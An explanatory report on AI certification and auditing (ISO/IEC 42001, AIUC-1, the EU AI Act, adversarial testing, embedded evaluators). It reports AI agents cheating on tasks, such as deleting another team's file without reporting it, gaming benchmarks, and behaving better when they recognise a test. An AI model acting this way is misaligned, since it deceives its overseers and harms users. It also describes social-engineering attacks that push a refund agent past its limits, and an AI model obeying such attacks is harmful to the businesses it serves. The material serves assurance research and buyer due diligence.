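Suppose the finance director's company also wants an AI agent that answers customers' complaints and issues refunds. The vendor lets the agent refund up to $100 without a person's approval. The director doesn't know that the vendor has four problems:

1. The $100 limit exists only in the agent's written instructions, and a customer who claims to be a store manager can talk the agent into refunding $900.
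2. A former employee can still log in and change the refund rules.
3. Nobody at the vendor is responsible for reviewing wrong refunds.
4. Two months after its audit, the vendor will switch to a new underlying model that is easier to persuade.

Whether an audit finds any of these depends on which certificate the vendor buys.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. Certification follows the usual three-year sequence of audits.

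An auditor would probably notice that nobody reviews wrong refunds, because a management system has to assign responsibilities. NSAI's recommended preparations include controls on testing and changing AI systems, so the auditor might also ask how the vendor tests a new model before switching to it. But the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", as Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes, so the vendor could record a decision to enforce the $100 limit through instructions alone and still pass. Unless the vendor's own tests had revealed the weakness, the auditor would have no obvious way to learn of it.

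A certified vendor may claim that a particular part of its organisation runs a management system that meets the standard. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for certifiers, clients may not put the certifier's mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself passed. The distinction is easy to miss. Google Cloud's page lists its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app as "certified", which a hurried buyer could take to mean that somebody tested Gemini's answers.

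Certifiers had no rules specific to this standard until ISO/IEC 42006 set requirements for them in 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. A certificate issued early that year can run until early 2028, so a buyer could reasonably ask whether the certifier's accreditation now covers those rules.

The ISO Survey, the main international count of certificates, gives no figure for ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2024 edition. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the results, lists 16 standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 with 96,709 certificates and one with only 26. The official counts also need careful interpretation, because the number for ISO 9001 rose from 837,978 to 1,474,118 in a year, which probably reflects a change in reporting more than new certificates.

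Some evidence suggests that companies buy the certificate mainly to show to others. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* reports that formal certification is less common among organisations that use AI only internally. These organisations can follow the standard without a certificate, and they have no customers to show one to. They may also run less risky systems, so the pattern doesn't prove that certificate holders care only about sales. But Aprio, an accounting firm recently accredited to certify against the standard, also emphasises sales. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* lists help with tenders and security reviews as the first benefits, ahead of managing AI risks.

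### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents that includes tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. According to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, the standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

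Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the perspective of an auditor at Schellman, the first firm AIUC approved to do these audits. The vendor chooses which agents to certify, and AIUC's staff then look for gaps between the vendor's practices and the standard. They help close the gaps and test the agents with simulated attacks. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

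One mandatory requirement, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, is that outside experts test at least every three months whether an agent takes unauthorised actions or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. This fits the refund agent well, because a competent tester would try to get a refund above $100, and pretending to be a manager is an obvious way to do it. The requirement should also help with the new model, because if the vendor switches two months after a test, the next test is due within about a month.

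The audit could also find the other two problems. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that performs these audits, reports that auditors must review the software's production code, configuration and logs, where a former employee's login might appear. The accountability requirements cover who owns each decision about the agent. But four to eight weeks is too short to show that a control works reliably over time, which a SOC 2 Type II report is meant to show.

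The AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, provided the quarterly tests continue. Fin, which sells AI customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that holders also receive a detailed audit report and a badge for their websites and sales material. It recommends asking for the report, which gives the test results and the version of the standard, and warns that certification doesn't guarantee safety. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser adds that buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

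Scope could matter even more than timing. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor can choose what to submit and which of the agent's tools the assessment includes. The vendor could get a version certified that only answers questions, then sell the director the version that issues refunds. KPMG (2026), for example, earned its certificate for a single platform, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests. The certificate is not evidence about KPMG's other AI tools.

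### Who controls AIUC-1

In most certification schemes, different organisations write the standard, approve the certifiers and issue the certificates. AIUC does all three, and it also runs the technical tests and sells insurance for AI agents. The auditors are separate firms, which gives them some independence from AIUC. They include BSI and Sensiba, which announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation (Sensiba, 2026). But AIUC also grants that accreditation, so no outside body vouches for the auditors' competence in this scheme.

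Zeltser cites one critic, Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC, for example, helps a vendor close gaps and then tests the result. If its staff overlooked a weakness in the refund limit during preparation, they might well overlook it again during testing. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier from advising clients on their management systems, because it would then be auditing its own advice.

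This help can also make agents safer. According to Fini, another vendor of customer-service agents, most of the engineering effort in certification goes into controls such as limits on an agent's tools and rules for handing a customer to a person. If AIUC's staff persuade the vendor to enforce the $100 limit in software, the agent becomes safer before anyone issues a certificate. That improvement would be a treatment effect, and forbidding advice might weaken it.

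Vendors choose their own AIUC-1 auditor, and Zeltser expects competition for repeat business to affect how closely auditors read the documents. Vendors can't choose a more lenient technical tester, however, because AIUC runs all the technical tests. AIUC itself earns more when more vendors pass, which could encourage it to be lenient. Its founders reply that lenient certification would cost them money through insurance claims.

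Certificate holders also help shape the requirements. ElevenLabs, for example, is both certified and a technical contributor to the standard. Companies that build agents know how agents fail, so excluding them would make the standard worse, but they also benefit from requirements they already meet. Customers have input too, since Sensiba reports that more than 250 security leaders from large companies support the standard. Outsiders could judge the scheme better if AIUC published how many agents fail their first tests, how many never pass, and what the failures were.

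### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Because it is still a pilot, nobody can yet know whether it reduces incidents or speeds up sales. The Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

The two parts would complement each other in the refund example. A SOC 2 accountant who samples the accounts of departed employees may find the open login, and AIUC's testers may find the weak refund limit:

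| Problem | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type II | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent can be talked past the $100 limit** | Only if the vendor's own tests found it | Unlikely | Likely, if refunds are in scope |
| **Former employee can still log in** | Possible | Likely, if the sample includes that person | Possible |
| **Nobody reviews wrong refunds** | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| **New model is easier to persuade** | Not before the next yearly audit, and only through records | Only through records of the change | Likely at the next quarterly test |

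These are judgements about a competent, honest audit with a suitable scope, so real audits may find less.

The combination could also improve oversight of the auditors. Accountants need a licence and their firms undergo peer review, while AIUC's auditors otherwise answer to AIUC. The Delve allegations suggest that this oversight can fail, and an accountant may not know how to attack an agent. The director should therefore ask whether the accountant's signed opinion covers the test results or only the controls around the agent. If it covers only the controls, she is still relying on AIUC alone for the number of successful attacks.

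### Conformity assessment in the EU

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires vendors of "high-risk" systems to show that the systems comply before selling them, a process called conformity assessment. High-risk systems include AI for choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces. An agent that refunds ordinary purchases isn't high-risk, so it needs no conformity assessment, though its vendor has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. Complying with the Act would therefore not reveal any of the four problems.

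If the vendor added a feature that decides which customers may pay in instalments, the system would become high-risk, because judging creditworthiness is on the list. The vendor would still do the assessment itself, checking its quality-management system and technical documents against the law. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. No outsider has to examine the system first, so the CE mark on such a system isn't a certificate.

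Outside assessment is compulsory for a smaller group. A company that sells facial identification needs an assessment by a notified body, an assessor that a government has approved for this work, unless the company fully applies the EU's official technical standards. AI that is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a toy, is assessed under the existing rules for that product, which may require a notified body.

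When a notified body assesses a listed system such as facial identification, it examines the company's quality management and the system's documentation. It must run its own tests if the company's tests don't satisfy it. This is stricter than a normal management-system audit, but the company usually picks the notified body, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat remains. Certificates last up to four years for listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products, though a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

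Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments made that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Researchers will therefore not have a full year of data on the effects of compulsory assessment until at least 2028. They could then compare systems just inside the high-risk category with similar ones just outside it, although vendors may redesign products to avoid the category.

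### Evidence on incidents

It is still unclear whether certified AI systems cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones. The available case for AIUC-1 is based on its tests and controls. Sigman and Fin both explain at length why a vendor should get certified, but neither cites an incident rate for certified agents or for similar agents without the certificate.

Certified and uncertified agents could differ greatly in safety without anyone being able to measure it yet. Suppose researchers matched 100 certified agents with 100 uncertified ones and followed them for a year. If 10% of the uncertified agents had a serious incident, the study would have a good chance of detecting a benefit only if the rate among certified agents were about 1%. It would probably miss a reduction to 5%, even though that would matter a great deal to customers.

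The evidence on whether better processes make AI systems safer is also limited. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of an outside review that covers both how an organisation develops a system and how well the system works. The reviewers interview everyone from managers to affected members of the public, score the answers and the technical evidence against a list of good practices, and recommend improvements.

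Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They found problems specific to each, and six experts gave their views on the method. These results suggest that an outsider can find faults worth fixing. But Kim and colleagues did not try to show that better processes lead to better results, which they think would require long studies across many fields. The same evidence is missing for ISO/IEC 42001, whose value for safety depends on that link.

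### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the nearest thing to a real test of compulsory AI audits. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city department that enforces the law, told the city council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that it forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

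The audit covers only discrimination by race and sex, comparing how often a tool favours applicants from each group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 42% of women, the women's impact ratio is 42 / 50, or 0.84. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply with it while using a badly biased tool, as long as the employer publishes the result.

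Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is hiding something or has nothing to audit.

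Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them. Suppose 200 employers audit their tools and 60 get a ratio below 0.8. If 40% of the other 140 publish their results, but only 5% of the 60 do, the public sees 56 good reports and 3 bad ones. About 95% of the published audits then show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of all audits.

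The city did little to correct this. In December 2025, the state comptroller published a review of the law's first two years that called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The 17 may include several at one company, and a potential problem isn't a proven violation. Still, the gap resembles the one between auditors and back-checks in Gujarat.

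The city had also relied on complaints, but received only two in two years. When the state's auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only 3 reached the right place. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain.

The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If stricter enforcement leads many more employers to publish audits, weak enforcement probably caused the low numbers in 2024; if it doesn't, the law's definition of a covered tool is the more likely explanation. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller measured whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly, so the law's effect on discrimination is unknown.

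The main lesson for other schemes is to check what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 lets the vendor decide which agent and tools to submit, and under the EU's AI Act the vendor makes the first judgement about whether its system is high-risk. A buyer can reduce the risk of a gap in coverage by writing the exact product, version and permitted actions into the contract. For the refund agent, the contract would require a certificate that covers refunds.

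### A shortage of qualified auditors

More demand for audits won't help much if few people can do them well. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market in its 2025 roadmap, but noted that independent firms are a relatively small part of it. Kim and colleagues say standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage.

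The roadmap identified three main obstacles to trustworthy audits: uneven quality, a shortage of skills, and companies' reluctance to give auditors the information they need. The government planned to bring together experts and industry bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need, and work out what access they should have. That government left office in 2026, so its successor may change these plans.

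A code of ethics alone would probably help least, since formal duties didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Skills and access are more promising, because even an honest auditor can't find the weak refund limit without knowing how to attack an agent and having permission to try.

Access also exposes the vendor's code, customer data and perhaps embarrassing failures to an outsider, so the vendor has little reason to grant it unless a customer or regulator insists. Before signing, the finance director could insist that the vendor give the auditor a working copy of the refund agent, with the same model, instructions and permissions as the one her customers will use.

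## Adversarial testing and sampling of AI systems

An auditor with a working copy of the refund agent can attack it and count how often it fails. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the 900 or so tests behind KPMG's certificate for aIQ Capture found no critical or major vulnerabilities. How much that should reassure a buyer depends on how the testers chose the tests and on what a sample of that size can show statistically.

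### How a test runs

According to Schellman, AIUC-1's tests mainly target hallucinations (false statements that an agent presents as fact), prompt injections, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. Harvey, a certified vendor of AI for lawyers, reports that the scheme's threat list has 86 risk categories and 73 attack categories. Roughly, a risk is something that could go wrong and an attack is a way to make it happen.

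For the refund agent, a test could run as follows:

1. The tester picks a risk from the list, such as a refund above the $100 limit, and an attack, such as pretending to be a store manager.
2. The tester, usually with help from an AI model, writes many versions of the scenario. In one the "manager" is angry, in another the request comes in Spanish, and in a third the claim is in a photographed receipt.
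3. The agent handles each version with its normal permissions but a dummy payment system.
4. The tester scores each run. A refund over $100 in the dummy system is a failure, whatever the agent wrote to the customer.
5. The tester grades each failure by severity. An unapproved $900 refund might be critical and a rude reply minor.
6. The vendor repairs the agent, and the tester runs the failed scenarios again along with new ones.

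A failure that leaves a trace in a payment system is easy to score, but judging whether an agent misled a customer or took an improper shortcut is harder. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting shortcuts, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses them. A certification tester could similarly leave a fake customer database within the agent's reach and record whether the agent opens it.

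The result also depends on how failures are graded by severity. A system with "no critical or major vulnerabilities" can still have minor ones, and a $150 refund could be placed in either category. Buyers should therefore ask how each grade is defined and how many failures received it.

Pairing every risk with every attack would give 6,278 combinations, and 900 tests could cover at most about one in seven of them. Many combinations make no sense for a particular agent, so this low coverage isn't a serious flaw in KPMG's test. But somebody has to decide which combinations to leave out, and that choice can matter as much as the number of tests.

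### What 900 clean tests can show

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of all its uses, and a tester draws n of those uses at random. The chance that the tester sees no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at the bound |
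|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

An agent that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass 900 random tests without a failure 41% of the time, so a test of this size often can't distinguish it from an agent that never fails. Detecting a one-in-a-thousand fault with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests. Harvey reports more than 3,000 tests with no critical failures.

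Whether 900 is enough depends on what the agent does. According to CFO Dive, aIQ Capture interviews KPMG's own staff by voice and turns what they know into material for client work, so people can catch many of its mistakes before they do harm. A payment agent that handles 30,000 invoices a year and fails at the 0.33% bound would make about 100 bad payments. Tahirkheli advises companies to match the amount of testing to an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact.

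Most certification tests will support a weaker conclusion than the table suggests. If a tester spread 900 tests evenly over the 86 risk categories, each category would get about ten, and ten clean tests allow a failure rate of up to 26% in that category. Testing 30 versions each of 30 stories gives less information than 900 independent tests because the versions are near-copies. If the scoring misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 900 clean tests doubles to 0.67%.

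Repairs also complicate the calculation. If the first round produces nine failures and the vendor fixes them, the agent may then pass the same 900 scenarios because the vendor has corrected its responses to those nine wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. Establishing the bound therefore requires 900 new scenarios. Even then, every extra round gives a bad agent another chance to pass. An agent that fails 0.33% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single round of 900 and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

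AIUC could measure how much the repairs made during certification reduce failures. Sensiba describes closing gaps before the technical tests start, so those tests can't show how much the repairs helped. If AIUC ran a random half of the 900 scenarios before the repairs and the other half after them, it would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%. No AI certification scheme seems to have published such a comparison.

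Announcements of certificates are often less useful to buyers than a count of test failures. In an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, Schellman's chief executive describes "some of the most rigorous technical testing" the firm has seen in its AI work, but a buyer can't work out a failure rate from that description.

### Why the bound doesn't hold against an attacker

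The 3/n rule assumes that the tester draws uses at random from those the agent will face. Testers who write attacks instead choose scenarios they expect to cause trouble, and almost no ordinary customer pretends to be a store manager. The bound is therefore probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. A tester could get a proper estimate by drawing 900 real requests at random from the customer's records and having the agent handle them.

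The bound may be far too optimistic against a determined attacker, who looks for one scenario that works and then repeats it. For example, the refund agent might pay out whenever a customer quotes a certain form number from an old staff manual. Perhaps one customer in a million would do so by chance, so a tester with 900 scenarios would almost certainly miss the flaw, but once somebody posts the number on a forum, every attempt that uses it will succeed.

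Results from a public competition suggest that a model's failure rate under attack depends heavily on who is attacking. Gray Swan, a security start-up, pays people to attack AI models, and its latest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got past a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. Some may have tried more often, but many likely found a technique and reused it.

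Attackers can also try repeatedly. The hardest model to break in that contest was broken in 0.3% of attempts, close to the bound from 900 clean tests. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 26% chance of breaking that model at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. The easiest model was broken in 11.4% of attempts, so an attacker would have about a 70% chance of at least one success in ten.

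These figures are for models attacked by people competing for prizes. A vendor can add defences around the model. For example, it could lock an account after five suspicious refund requests, which would make the thousandth attempt much harder to reach. A tester can check such a lock directly. A fixed dollar limit in the payment software is better still, because no wording of a request can change it.

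### Telling products apart

A buyer who only wants to know which of two products is better needs less from a test, because the tester can run the same scenarios on both. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it satisfies the check on a task without doing the job properly, or does something it shouldn't to get the job done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

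Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, running each version of a scenario five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The design implies at least 125 runs per model, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Small gaps between scores mean much less, so GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is not clearly worse than Astra's 0.8%. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios or that it cheats occasionally in many, and a buyer would want to know which.

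The wording of a task can also determine what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the test was of "your ability" to play chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined that phrase to exclude outside help, the model used the program in none of 5 games. Five games is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be luck. The original instruction could be honestly misread, and certification tests need rules clear enough to avoid this.

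A simple pass or fail would hide most of these differences. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber-security tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). All five would have failed a certification that allowed no cheating, and might all have passed a more lenient one. Published cheating rates let the finance director compare the models.

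Another advantage of Gray Swan's tracker over a certificate is that the vendor doesn't apply for it. Gray Swan says it tests each new release and publishes every result, so a developer can't hide a bad score by withdrawing. But the tracker covers models in Gray Swan's own scenarios, while the director is buying a vendor's agent with its own instructions and limits. She could use the tracker to ask why a vendor built its payment agent on a model that often cheats.

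It isn't yet known whether models with better scores cause fewer incidents. The optimistic case for the test is in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The idea is plausible, but checking it would require incident reports from companies that use different models for similar work.

### When a good result stops being true

Test results become less useful once the questions are public. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from a well-known cyber-security benchmark and inspected the record of every attempt. Under normal conditions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Counting only passes without cheating, the success rate was 26.1%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of records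 and 3.4% of successful ones, so a light inspection can miss most of the cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the frequency of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more.

A vendor seeking certification can exploit a known test. If it learns that the tester will pretend to be a store manager, it can block the words "store manager" and leave the agent open to someone posing as a "regional director". Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through its competitions. A certifier could do the same, and give the vendor examples of each kind of failure without revealing the test scenarios.

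A clean result may also flatter a model that recognises the test and behaves better during it.

The tested agent may also differ from the one the customer uses. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC tests systems in production, which should prevent a vendor from preparing a more cautious version for the test. But a customer can change the agent after buying it. If the director connects her agent to a second bank account that the tested version couldn't reach, she is using a setup that nobody has tested. The audit report should list the model, instructions, tools and permissions that the tester used, so that she can compare them with her own.

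Model updates create the same problem over time. Gray Swan's reports on two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Hydrogen and Neon, are dated six days apart. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. A vendor that promises only an agent "built on Gemini 4" could switch from one to the other without breaking its promise. If a vendor changes models every month and the certifier tests every quarter, two out of three versions go untested.

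A short test before each change would close much of the gap. If a system fails in 1% of cases, about 300 new scenarios give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The director could require this test in her contract, along with notice when the model changes.

### The case for looking inside the developer

Even a perfect test of the refund agent covers only its behaviour. The vendor probably didn't train the underlying model and may know little about how it was trained. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need access to the developers themselves. It proposes that independent experts audit the companies behind the most capable models, using confidential information to check their safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards.

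Most outside assessments currently rely on public information. According to Brundage and colleagues, that information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply elsewhere, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing everything wouldn't solve this, because some details would help criminals or competitors, and other details take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading private accounts and publishing an opinion.

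The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm before its release and safety depends partly on who makes decisions and how. Their scope would resemble that of a management-system audit, but auditors would also examine the models and choose their own measures of success.

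Because audits can differ greatly in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. AAL-1 matches current best practice. At AAL-2, auditors use more confidential information, trust the company's statements less and examine its risks more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 for the leading companies in the near term. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

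Stating an audit's assurance level would help buyers who now treat weak and strong audits alike. Readers of an AAL-1 report would know that a dishonest company could still have fooled the auditor, a warning that most certificates omit.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, major releases and serious incidents would trigger new ones, and software would monitor the rest continuously. Under this scheme, the refund agent's certificate would lapse on the day the vendor switched models instead of at the end of its 12 months.

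To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend measures similar to those the Gujarat experiment would suggest: standard terms that stop companies from shopping for friendly auditors, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that would do such audits, including AIUC, METR and Apollo Research. These contributors know the practical difficulties, but their organisations would gain work if governments adopted the plan.

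In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models were behind a serious breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, draws a similar conclusion from this incident in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that the problem arose well before a finished model existed, so a test of the final version could not have caught it, and outsiders would have had to be present during development.

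### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, both companies began to embed outside evaluators. These evaluators work at the company, in some cases with access close to an employee's, and publish reports. They don't issue certificates, and nobody has set a pass mark.

In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

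A month later, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the qualities the company wants in an evaluator, including owning no Anthropic shares and not depending on Anthropic financially. Accenture seems to meet the condition of financial independence less well, though a company of its size could survive losing one client. METR's six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

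METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and did so.

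METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left this out. Readers still can't check the reasoning, because they can't see much of the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the work, much as the colleges did with back-checks in Gujarat.

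OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

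OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. The assessors' right to describe the limits on their access is therefore valuable, because readers might otherwise assume that they saw everything.

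Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, soon after endorsing editorial independence. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, a reasonable concern when evaluators might later work at a rival. But the same information can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk.

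The companies also choose their evaluators and can decline a test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A developer that can turn down one evaluator and invite another has much the same freedom as a vendor choosing its certifier, even if every evaluator it invites is honest.

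Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to "verify" or "audit" the largest risks. Developers rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove wrong, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on a few evaluators' private judgement, so redacting evidence does more harm than it first appears to. The refund agent is easier to certify because its vendor can make a precise claim, that no customer can get more than $100 without a person's approval, and a tester can try to prove it false.

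## Liability and insurance as a check on certifiers

Suppose a certifier states that no customer can get more than $100 from an AI refund agent without a person's approval, and a gang posing as store managers then takes $400,000 in a weekend. The vendor may owe the company that bought the agent some compensation under their contract. The certifier has no contract with that company and has already collected its fee, so the mistake hurts it only if the news damages its reputation or a court makes it pay.

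If people who suffer a loss can sue the certifier, it has a reason to look harder and to report what it finds. In the earlier example, a certifier earned $40,000 by passing a client that should have failed, and with a 5% chance of exposure its expected loss was only $25,000. If exposure also brings a 10% chance of a $10m judgment, the expected loss rises to $75,000 and the certifier does better by failing the client.

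Insurers and customers can also drop a vendor that fails its audit, so the vendor loses more if someone catches it faking compliance. But the certifier gains no new reason to be strict, and a vendor with more to lose from failing will look harder for a lenient certifier.

Alternatively, an insurer could write the standard. Because it pays for covered losses when insured agents fail, it has a reason to require controls that prevent claims and to leave out paperwork that doesn't. But it has no such reason to prevent losses that its policies exclude.

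Lawsuits against certifiers have the longest record, mostly from industries that have nothing to do with software.

### Thirteen inspections of an implant maker

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold almost a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010. PIP's notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, approved the company's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. Two months after the last visit, the French regulator inspected PIP and found that it had filled many implants with an unapproved gel. Criminal investigators traced the switch to October 2002.

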